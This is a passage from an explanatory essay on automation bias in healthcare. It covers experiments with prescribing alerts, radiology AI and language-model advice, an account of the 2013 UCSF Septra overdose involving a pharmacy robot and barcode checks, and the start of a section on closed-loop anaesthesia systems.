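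The missing warnings may not explain all of the extra omissions. Whenever the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about another one. A student who had dealt with the false alert may have felt that she had found the patient's problem and could move on. Separating the two effects would require scenarios in which the software misses the dangerous medicine without giving a false alert.

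The students did not always follow the software's advice. Many of those who overrode a false alert had looked the drug up, and one explained, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information." But some had trouble recognising good advice as well as bad. Students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios, sometimes because the patient was already taking the drug.

Lyell and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as the error rates of working doctors. The participants were beginners, the patients were fictional, and the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them, a far higher error rate than any hospital would accept. Comparing the columns is more useful, because the same students worked under all three conditions.

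### What the students looked up

The computer also logged when students opened the drug reference and how long they kept it open. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses those logs, excluding the scenarios with interruptions. Eleven students never opened the reference, and 34 opened it for every patient.

Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the software failed to flag it than when the alerts were off. When the software correctly flagged the medicine, about as many students looked it up as when they had no software. The alerts apparently influenced which medicines the students checked, and a missing alert made them less likely to check the dangerous one.

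Students also spent less of their time reading the reference when they had alerts. In scenarios where they opened it, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who missed the dangerous medicine had spent a slightly smaller share of their time reading than those who caught it (24.7% against 28.4%).

Opening the right page often did not help. With wrong alerts, 46% of participants missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the page that would have revealed the problem, compared with 35% without alerts. Of those who looked up the medicine named in a false alert, 45.9% withheld it although the page contradicted the alert. The earlier calculation about the night nurse assumed that a check catches four errors in five. Here, participants who checked caught little more than half of the false alerts, so telling people to check more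 would have prevented only some of the errors.

*Reduced Verification* states that less checking very likely caused more errors. That seems right for the false alerts, where looking at the reference could show that the alert was wrong. But the researchers did not randomly assign who would check. Students who know more pharmacology are probably better at guessing which drug to look up and at understanding what they read, so their knowledge may explain some of the link between checking and success.

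### Whether a heavier load made it worse

Challen and colleagues say that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The prescribing experiment tested two kinds of extra load but did not cover shifts.

Complex scenarios had eight medicines and nine other facts about the patient, such as allergies and test results, while simple scenarios had three of each. In some simple scenarios, a task interrupted the students while they were viewing drug information. They had to find three facts, remember them and calculate a dose before they could continue.

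| Scenario | Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine, wrong alerts | Withheld the safe medicine, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Neither kind of load increased automation bias. When alerts were wrong, students in complex scenarios made slightly fewer errors than students in simple ones, and interrupted students withheld the safe medicine slightly less often than uninterrupted ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Lyell and colleagues had expected complexity to have an effect, and they contrast their result with an experiment on monitoring gauges in which harder tasks made people perform worse. But they also cite a study of general practitioners in which case difficulty had no effect on commission errors.

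The experiment was a weak test of overload. Students missed about half of the dangerous medicines without alerts in both the simple and complex scenarios, and Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two levels were too similar. The interruptions were also mild, because students could take their time and their half-finished orders stayed on the screen. More seriously, the interruption appeared only while a student was viewing drug information, so students who never triggered it were left out of the comparison. The experiment could therefore show whether an interruption spoils a check already begun, but not whether interruptions discourage people from starting one.

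The logs do contain a sign that load affects checking. Students typically spent 2 minutes 45 seconds on a simple scenario, with three medicines, and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a complex one, with eight. The share of that time they spent in the drug reference fell from 33.6% to 19.5%. Multiplying these figures gives about 55 seconds of reading for the simple scenario and 63 seconds for the complex one, or 18 seconds per medicine against 8. This estimate is rough, because it multiplies a median by an average and covers only students who opened the reference, but students seem to have spent nearly the same total time checking almost three times as many drugs.

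This happened with and without alerts. The statistical analysis found no evidence that complexity reduced checking more when the software was on. Students were also about as likely to look up the medicine that mattered in complex scenarios as in simple ones. These results suggest that a bigger task makes people check each item less but doesn't make them rely more on the software. They therefore don't support the first link in the chain, from overload to delegation.

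*Reduced Verification* summarises another analysis of the same experiment, which examined the students' mental load. The students found complex scenarios more demanding than simple ones. However, those who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower mental load than those who caught it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if overload caused the misses.

The students probably reported a low mental load because they skipped the checking, which is likely most of the work. Comparing eight drugs with nine facts about a patient and with each other is tiring. Mental load is therefore hard to use as evidence in either direction. A nurse with twelve patients might hand decisions to software because her load had become unbearable, and then report a moderate load because she had handed them over. The complex scenarios avoid this problem because the researchers set the load themselves, but they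 were hardly comparable to the eighth hour of a night shift.

### Mammograms and experience

The prescribing students were beginners, and experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how likely a finding is to be cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had made up, though the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

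| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of these mammograms.

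Every mammogram had a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the harm done by a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. The suggestions were also wrong often, for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the second set, so a radiologist who accepted all of them would have got 70% right. If the percentages in the table apply to that set, the very experienced radiologists got about 71% right and the inexperienced about 62%, so the inexperienced would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They misread most of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions, and rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions.

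In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

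Thirty readings per group probably means three people per group, so this is weak evidence that top experts are immune. It also conflicts with the mammogram experiment, where the most experienced readers did badly. The results may differ because the aneurysm software's advice was easier to check. The software marked a spot on the image, where an expert can recognise a harmless variation in the artery. A suggested BI-RADS category is an assessment of the whole image, with no particular spot to inspect. In 2016 PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, described the evidence on experience as conflicting. The later reader studies suggest that experience in the task helps, but to widely varying degrees.

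### A language model's mistakes

Language models such as ChatGPT give advice in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested it directly. Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues have tested the narrower question of whether doctors with training in AI still make mistakes when a language model's advice contains errors.

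In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could see ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

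Three doctors scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The tested doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

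These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice must have found the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, since the average of 90.5% and 62% is about 76%. That is a serious drop, but most doctors still reached the right diagnosis, unlike most of the radiologists. Some of the doctors never opened the flawed advice, so its effect on those who did was presumably larger.

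Like the mammogram experiment, the trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice made doctors worse than they would have been alone. It shows only that they did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, which would be true even if they treated the model as one opinion among several. Every doctor also took the same 20-hour course, so the trial shows that training did not remove the problem, but not whether it helped. The trial did not vary the workload either. LUMS, the university where Qazi works, cites Pakistan's shortage of specialists and high patient loads as causes of diagnostic error, but each doctor in the trial had over twelve minutes per case.

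Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in June 2026. Two groups, totalling 72 doctors with AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice to both groups contained errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light that combined the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

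The second trial can't confirm or contradict the first, because nobody in it received error-free advice. It does suggest that doctors can do better with unreliable advice if they are warned which cases to doubt. But because the warning also came from software, doctors may have examined the doubtful cases more carefully, or they may have shifted their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light. Planting errors in the traffic light's warnings would help to show which they did.

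Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the paper presents this as compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. That conclusion seems too strong, because if the chatbot's assessment is good, a doctor who copies it and a doctor who thinks for herself will write similar notes. The trial did not plant errors in the advice, which would have made it possible to tell these doctors apart.

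### Errors prevented and errors caused

Experiments with planted errors test how people respond to wrong advice, but most advice from a decent system is right. A hospital that switched off its prescribing alerts to avoid automation bias would no longer prevent the errors that correct alerts catch. The students in the prescribing experiment also worked without alerts, so the harm from wrong alerts can be compared with the benefit of correct ones.

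Adding omission and commission errors together, students made 56.5 of these errors per 100 scenarios with no alerts, 13.6 with correct alerts and 142.1 with wrong ones. The last figure can exceed 100 because a student could make both errors for the same patient. Correct alerts therefore prevented about 43 errors per 100 scenarios, and wrong alerts caused about 86, so one scenario with wrong alerts cancels the benefit of two with correct ones. For software that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong,

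change in errors per 100 scenarios = 86 × share wrong − 43 × share right.

The software prevents more errors than it causes as long as it is wrong in fewer than a third of scenarios. Students make about 30 fewer errors per 100 scenarios than they would alone if it is wrong in 10% of them, and about 40 fewer if it is wrong in 2%.

The result would hardly change even if, as Lyell and colleagues argue, people check reliable software less and so catch even fewer of its rare errors. If every student accepted every wrong alert and missed every dangerous medicine that the software missed, wrong alerts would cause 143.5 extra errors per 100 scenarios instead of 86. Software that was wrong 2% of the time would still prevent about 39 errors per 100 scenarios overall.

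A more serious problem with the calculation is that every invented patient had a dangerous prescription. On a real ward most prescriptions are fine, so a correct alert has fewer chances to help, while a false one can appear for any patient. The calculation also treats withholding a medicine as equal to giving a potentially lethal one. So the break-even point of one third doesn't apply to hospitals, although fairly reliable alerts probably still prevent more errors there than they cause.

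Lyell and colleagues also report that, when errors unrelated to the alerts are included, such as copying a dose wrongly, correct alerts reduced total errors by 58.8% and wrong alerts increased them by 86.6%. The increase is probably overstated, because the counts appear to cover 356 scenarios with wrong alerts but only 324 without alerts, where more students had failed to trigger the interruption. The increase per scenario would be about 70%.

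Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a language model and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have asked it poor questions or disbelieved good answers, but either way they got little of the possible benefit. An experiment that only counted how often they accepted wrong advice might have missed this problem.

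*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they flagged, by 7% and raised their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly left unflagged, by 28%. Reading time fell from 21 seconds per examination to 13. More healthy women avoid a false alarm, but more women with cancer go home without a diagnosis, and counting errors cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The effects may differ in practice, because the study included far more cancers than a screening programme would see and did not show radiologists the women's previous images. The time saving may not be general either. An earlier study that the paper cites found that reading took longer with AI, 72 seconds instead of 63.

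### Deferring while knowing the patient

All of these experiments measured doctors' answers, and some also measured their checking, but none measured what the doctors knew about the patient. A doctor who accepts wrong advice may know the patient well and decide that the software is more likely to be right than she is, so accepting the advice does not by itself show that she has lost track of the patient's condition.

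Some students opened the drug reference, found nothing wrong with the medicine and withheld it anyway. Some of them may have read carelessly. Others may have understood both the patient and the reference, and still thought that leaving out a drug was safer than ignoring a warning.

Deferring can even be the sensible choice. Suppose that a radiologist gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right on her own. She has just seen the software get ten out of ten right, and cautiously guesses that it is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the software is right is

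0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

So she should usually defer to the software when they disagree, however closely she has studied the image. But if the software is right only 70% of the time, as in the second set of mammograms, the same calculation gives it a 37% chance of being right, and she should trust herself. If she deferred to it then because she overestimated its reliability, she would still have seen everything on the image that she would have seen without it.

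Definitions of automation bias tend not to distinguish between the reasons a doctor might give the same wrong answer as a computer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, counts any trainee radiologist's answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This includes answers from trainees who would have made the same mistake alone and from those who saw the problem but deferred to the AI.

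In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, another 2026 study, trainees rated mammograms alone, then reconsidered with AI and were asked why they had changed their minds. Their reasons for changing a rating were fairly evenly divided between the AI highlighting something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. People aren't always right about their own reasons, but these answers show that following a machine can teach trainees more about the image, as when it points out a missed finding, or can make them surer without teaching them anything new about it.

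*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that doctors deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before making their own judgment. This is some indirect evidence that advice can replace a doctor's own assessment, since these doctors may never have formed a full picture of the case. But they may also have formed one and given it less weight because they had already read a persuasive answer.

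Qazi's trials come closest to measuring understanding, because the doctors had to give evidence for and against each diagnosis. A doctor who had stopped thinking about the case would presumably do this badly. However, the published scores combine the evidence with the diagnosis and the next steps, so they don't show whether doctors who chose the wrong disease had also misunderstood the facts. A written case also stays the same while the doctor works on it, so the trials couldn't test whether doctors notice when a patient gets worse.

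## A pharmacy robot and an overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013 a nurse at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 38 times his usual dose of an antibiotic. A doctor had made the first mistake by ordering the dose in the wrong unit. The hospital's machines then carried out her order as written, and two people who could have stopped it let it through.

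Most of the public record comes from Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, who interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. He calls the boy Pablo Garcia. Wachter held a senior post at the hospital, which gave him unusual access but may have made him gentler on his colleagues. The order came to 38½ tablets, which some accounts round to 38 or 39.

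### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel problems, and he had come in for a colonoscopy. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says everybody knew the boy took one Septra tablet twice a day at home. Septra combines two drugs. Doctors calculate the dose from one of them, trimethoprim, and a double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of it, according to Pfizer's *SEPTRA Tablets* (2018).

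Doctors often order children's medicines by body weight, so the order screen accepted either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, reports that the screen defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg. Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, writes that it defaulted to the unit last used. Both accounts can be true if the screen started in milligrams per kilogram because of the boy's weight and kept that unit when the doctor revised her order.

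She revised it because the pharmacist had asked her to change the dose to 160 mg. He may have asked because the first dose was more than one 160 mg tablet. UCSF's current guide, *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals*, recommends 5 mg per kilogram, up to 160 mg, for a mild or moderate infection. If her first order used the same rate without the cap, it came to 192.5 mg for this boy, about a fifth more than one tablet.

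The doctor, a resident (a qualified doctor still in specialist training), typed 160 and meant milligrams. The software took it as milligrams per kilogram:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The number of tablets equals the boy's weight in kilograms, because the number she typed happened to be the strength of one tablet. If EyeWorld is right about the default, the screen would have started in milligrams had he weighed two kilograms more, and the same entry would have produced one tablet.

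The software could have blocked such a dose. Even for a severe infection, UCSF's current guide allows a single oral dose of at most 320 mg, and this order was 19 times that. The hospital could also have left the dose unit blank and made the doctor choose one each time. Wachter writes that few systems do this because of the extra clicks. A reader quotes the passage in *The Overdose* (2015), a MetaFilter forum discussion of the case.

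### Two people approved the dose

When the doctor signed the order, an alert appeared. She had dozens of unfinished tasks and more sick children to see. According to Wachter's account in EyeWorld, she assumed the alert was another clinically insignificant one and dismissed it. She believed she had just entered the dose the pharmacist wanted. The order would also go back to him before anyone gave the drug, because UCSF did not let orders go straight from doctors to nurses, according to The Digital Doctor's *The Pharmacist*.

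The pharmacist had to approve every medication order for the children's wards. He and three other pharmacists worked in a room that Wachter compares to a Winnebago, a large camper van. He too received an alert and ignored it. He was expecting a corrected order for 160 mg, and the new order had a 160 in it and a doctor's signature. That probably made the mistake harder to see, because he had already dealt with this patient's problem once. Wachter's interviewer on Lean Blog recalls from the book that the pharmacist trusted the doctor and thought the dose might be part of a new research protocol.

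Both of them were seeing many other alerts. Wachter reports about 350,000 medication orders a month, with pop-up alerts to pharmacists on nearly half of them. That is up to 175,000 a month, or about 5,800 a day. At a minute each, the alerts would take pharmacists about 97 hours a day, or twelve people working eight-hour shifts.

Doctors received only 17,000 alerts a month, or about one for every 20 orders. The number of alerts therefore better explains why the pharmacist approved the order than why the doctor clicked past the alert. But people can learn to dismiss even occasional alerts if nearly all of them are pointless.

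### Alerts that nearly everyone overrides

UCSF was not unusual. At a roundtable published by BMJ (2022), David Bates, who studies medical errors, said that staff at his institution override about 98% of medication alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where software issued 4.4 million alerts on 5.1 million prescribed medicines. It found 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, and staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

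Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't show that staff are careless. For a conference abstract from the American College of Clinical Pharmacy (ACCP, 2018), reviewers judged whether prescribers had been right to override warnings about drug interactions.

| Severity of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 87.3% | 0.5% |
| Lower | 95.8% | 68.7% |

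The abstract reports that 45.4% of overrides were appropriate, but that figure gives too much weight to highest-severity alerts, because the reviewers looked at every override of those and only a sample of the rest. Weighting the two groups by their real numbers raises the share to about 68%. Most overrides were therefore appropriate, but prescribers overrode highest-severity alerts almost as often as the others, and were nearly always wrong to do so. This is what one would expect if prescribers had learned from frequent false alarms to dismiss alerts without reading them.

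A study of antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts found that many overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms, according to a summary on PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency. The researchers used their results to remove some useless alerts. Even so, most studies of how alerts affect prescribing find a benefit, according to another PSNet commentary. One doctor told EyeWorld that staff at the Wilmer Eye Institute in Baltimore leave an alert off unless they have a compelling reason to turn it on. There is no consensus on the best approach, according to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer on the subject.

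### The robot packed the order exactly

The approved order went to a robot that UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. It takes tablets from the shelves, seals them in barcoded packages and binds the packages with plastic rings. The boy's tablets filled about half a dozen rings. A van took them to his ward, and technicians put them in a bin for the nurse.

The robot counted and packed the tablets but had no part in choosing the dose. Because it did this work, staff lost a chance to notice how many tablets had been ordered. *The Robot*, from The Digital Doctor, describes how a technician reads a label and gathers the tablets by hand for orders that don't go to the robot. Wachter thinks a technician pouring out 39 tablets would have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

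The hospital had also stopped having a person check the robot's work. The pharmacist told Wachter that the reasoning was "you're paying so much money because it's so accurate", in a passage that the writer Nicholas Carr quotes on his blog, Rough Type. But accurate packing doesn't protect a patient when the order itself is wrong. A pharmacist who checked the robot's finished packages would also have been checking the order, even if nobody had described that as part of the job.

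A technician might still have filled the order. PSNet describes a nurse at another hospital who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as 8,000 mg. She collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two drip bags for the dose. Although she handled this absurd quantity herself, she still gave it, and the patient died within minutes.

### The nurse had doubts

The nurse who received the boy's tablets had been in the job for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. The dose seemed large to her. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse but decided against it because the head nurse was busy. Wachter adds that she didn't want to look stupid and didn't feel she had permission to stop the process.

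According to EyeWorld, she had only given Septra as a liquid or into a vein, so she may not have known what a normal number of tablets looked like. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Salber says the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, which would have made the pile seem less strange.

The nurse knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she trusted the barcode scan to confirm whether it was right. When she scanned the first tablet, the system called for 38 more, which she took as a second opinion on the dose. As Wachter puts it, however, "the barcode's job is to defend the order." The scan only compares the medicine in a nurse's hand with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong quantity but not a mistake in the order itself.

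She unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and the boy swallowed them all. When Wachter later asked what she had been thinking, she said she had thought the boy was such a good kid for taking them, and then she started crying.

She reached the first of Endsley's three levels of awareness because she noticed the number. She missed the second because she explained it wrongly, so she had no reason to foresee an overdose. Unlike the night nurse who can only read out a ranking, this nurse was with her patient and thinking about him, but she lacked the knowledge to override the barcode check.

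### What happened to the boy

Just after midnight on 27 July, the boy complained of numbness and tingling. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he was also anxious and mildly confused, and that staff discovered the error only after these complaints. Two hours later the tingling was worse. He then had a grand mal seizure, a convulsion of the whole body, and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

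The hospital fired nobody. It investigated and attributed the overdose to an overly complex ordering program, a busy and distracting pharmacy, alert fatigue, the use of a nurse from another ward, and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning authority or the computer, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015). Wachter told Lean Blog that UCSF decided to discuss the case openly because other hospitals were seeing similar errors. He didn't say there what UCSF changed in the order screen or the robot's checks. After a default setting caused a phenytoin error at another hospital, that hospital changed the default from three times a day to once a day, PSNet reports.

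### The case for calling it complacency

Carr finds both automation complacency and automation bias in the overdose. He thinks the sealed, barcoded packages made the dose look official, which practically guaranteed that the nurse would set her doubts aside. The Hospitalist also stresses the human decisions, saying that each time, the safety systems flagged the dose and someone chose to keep it. That is true of the doctor and the pharmacist but not of the nurse, because the barcode system confirmed the dose.

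Some of Wachter's own comments support this reading. He told The World that people defer to technology because they are "used to it being righter than we are", and he told Lean Blog that they begin to turn their brains off. The boy's usual dose of one tablet was known, and either the doctor or the pharmacist could have compared it with 38½. A MetaFilter reader who had worked in pharmacies recalled that nurses had a hard rule never to give ten times a dose or more without questioning it. A nurse could follow that rule by making a phone call, without understanding the software.

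Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada Automation Bias and Automation Complacency* (2016) describes a similar case at another hospital, in which a nurse's check indicated the correct patient, drug and dose of insulin. She gave the injection, felt uneasy and only then looked at the patient's records, which showed that he had been taking 10 units before he came in. She treated him in time to prevent serious harm. The article argues that nurses used to check the records before giving such a dose, and that trust in the technology reversed the order.

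At DeKalb Medical, staff gave a patient with dementia ten times the maximum daily dose of a heart drug, and the patient died. PSQH's *Case study* reports that many of the hospital's reforms aimed to reduce overreliance on technology. The hospital's head of patient care said that staff had become "very task-oriented" when they worked with electronic records. But she said this after the death, and it doesn't show that the same staff had paid more attention to patients when they used paper.

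### The case for blaming the design

Unit mix-ups and ignored warnings also happen without a robot or a barcode. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient at a rehabilitation centre who received 625 micrograms of digoxin, a heart drug, instead of about 62. A medication list left out the unit. A pharmacist overrode a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, and a nurse copied the order by hand and gave the drug. As in San Francisco, each person passed on a mistake that someone else had already approved.

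Poor design often causes such errors. Usability experts reviewed 18 fundamental problems that researchers had found in computerised ordering systems and traced 12 of them to design flaws, according to PSNet. The UCSF order screen is a clear example, because the doctor typed the right number without noticing that the unit changed its meaning.

Whether the charge of complacency is fair depends on how much checking was warranted and possible. The pharmacists could not have carefully investigated up to 5,800 alerts a day, so they had to dismiss most of them. Nothing about the alert for the boy's dose made the pharmacist or the doctor stop. They certainly checked this order too little, but nobody can say whether they generally checked less than they should have, because the share of UCSF's alerts that were useful has not been published.

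The charge doesn't fit the nurse well either. She was suspicious and used the check the hospital had given her, though she misunderstood what it could show. Automation bias describes her decision more accurately, since she could have phoned the pharmacy or looked up the boy's usual dose. But she would have had to do so on an unfamiliar ward, with the head nurse busy, and despite three apparent approvals.

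The hospital's decision to stop having pharmacists check the robot's output is the clearest case of people checking less because a machine seemed reliable. If any decision in this story was complacent, it was probably that one. The managers who made it had time to ask what the old check had been catching, unlike staff handling alerts in a cramped pharmacy.

Wachter blames the overdose on several defences failing together, though he doesn't blame the system for every failure. He told Lean Blog that when hospital staff clean their hands only half the time, with gel dispensers every three feet, the cause is a lack of accountability. To explain the overdose, he draws on the psychologist James Reason's model of safety checks as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. In an excerpt on Longreads, he argues that shrinking the holes or adding slices does more good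 than trying to rid people of error. The model assumes that the checks are independent, but at UCSF the nurse counted the earlier approvals as evidence and the barcode system relied on the order itself.

The case doesn't show how much overload contributed. Wachter reports that the doctor and the pharmacist had heavy workloads and that the head nurse on the ward was busy, but there is no record of how the same people handled such an order on a quiet day. The doctor might have dismissed the alert even if she had no other tasks waiting. Poor software design is still the stronger explanation for her error and the pharmacist's, because a dose limit they could not override would have stopped this order however tired or trusting they were.

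### How often robots and barcodes fail

One overdose is weak evidence of how often such systems fail. UCSF handled 350,000 orders a month, or about 4.2 million a year. If this was the only error of its size that year, the rate of such errors was about one in 4.2 million orders. But the case became famous because the boy nearly died, and a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

Figures from PSNet suggest that a count of injuries would miss most dosing errors. In a 2006–2007 analysis of a US database of medication errors, a third of the errors involving children were wrong doses or quantities, and 2.5% of those dosing errors led to harm, or one for every 39 that were harmless. The database includes only errors that someone noticed and reported, so the true number of harmless ones is probably higher.

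Before the accident, UCSF (2011) reported that its robot had made no errors in the 350,000 doses it prepared while the hospital was phasing it in. If errors are independent, that result is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to about one in 117,000, which would still be very accurate. However, the hospital did not report how many errors people made in preparing similar doses, so the figure doesn't show how many the robot prevented. The figure may also cover only packing errors, in which case the boy's 38½ tablets would have counted as error-free.

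Barcode checks have a similar limit, and they also depend on how nurses use them. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) classifies the ways clinicians get around the scanning procedure, along with their causes and possible consequences. A hospital that counts only completed scans would miss some of these workarounds. The nurse at UCSF used no workaround, but her scan still gave her false confidence.

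Wachter has no doubt that computers make care safer overall. He told The World that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records and barcodes, and that "the old days were pretty bad." He is an expert who knows the worst case closely, but his judgment isn't a measurement. To measure the benefit, a hospital would have to count wrong doses before and after installing the machines, including those that exactly matched a wrong order.

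## Machines that adjust anaesthesia and drugs by themselves

In San Francisco a doctor entered the dose and the machines delivered it. Some machines in operating theatres and intensive care units also choose the dose and keep adjusting it. Trials show that these closed-loop systems usually keep a patient's readings steadier than people do. It is much less clear whether the clinician supervising the machine still knows how the patient is doing.

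### The parts of the loop

*Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* defines automation as a machine's ability to change what it does, without direct input, to reach a goal the user has set. A device that automatically doses propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious during surgery, needs a sensor, a target, a control rule and a pump.

The sensor is a strip of electrodes on the forehead. A monitor converts the brain's electrical activity into the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100. Someone fully awake scores near 100, and anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during an operation. Single readings fluctuate, so the device averages them. The system in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* took a reading every five seconds and averaged the readings over three minutes.

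The anaesthetist sets the target BIS, say 50. The control rule turns the gap between the average and the target into a change of dose. Suppose the device is aiming for 3.0 micrograms of propofol per millilitre of blood, and its rule adds 0.05 for each point of BIS above the target. If the average is 58, the device adds 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 and aims for 3.4. The pump speeds up until the concentration estimated by a model of how the body handles propofol reaches 3.4. The extra drug lowers the BIS, and the cycle starts again.

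Propofol takes time to work, so a simple dosing rule can overshoot by adding more before the last increase has taken effect. Many blood-pressure controllers therefore respond to the size of the gap between measured and target pressure, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. But a more elaborate rule can do worse. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood-pressure controller for women in childbirth whose typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1% after its developers upgraded it to react to the speed of change, probably because it was reacting to noise from the finger sensor.

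Companies in Japan have promoted automated anaesthesia since 2023, but *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* (2025) notes that anaesthetists still have to switch the systems between modes by hand as a patient goes to sleep and wakes up.

### How well the machines hold the target

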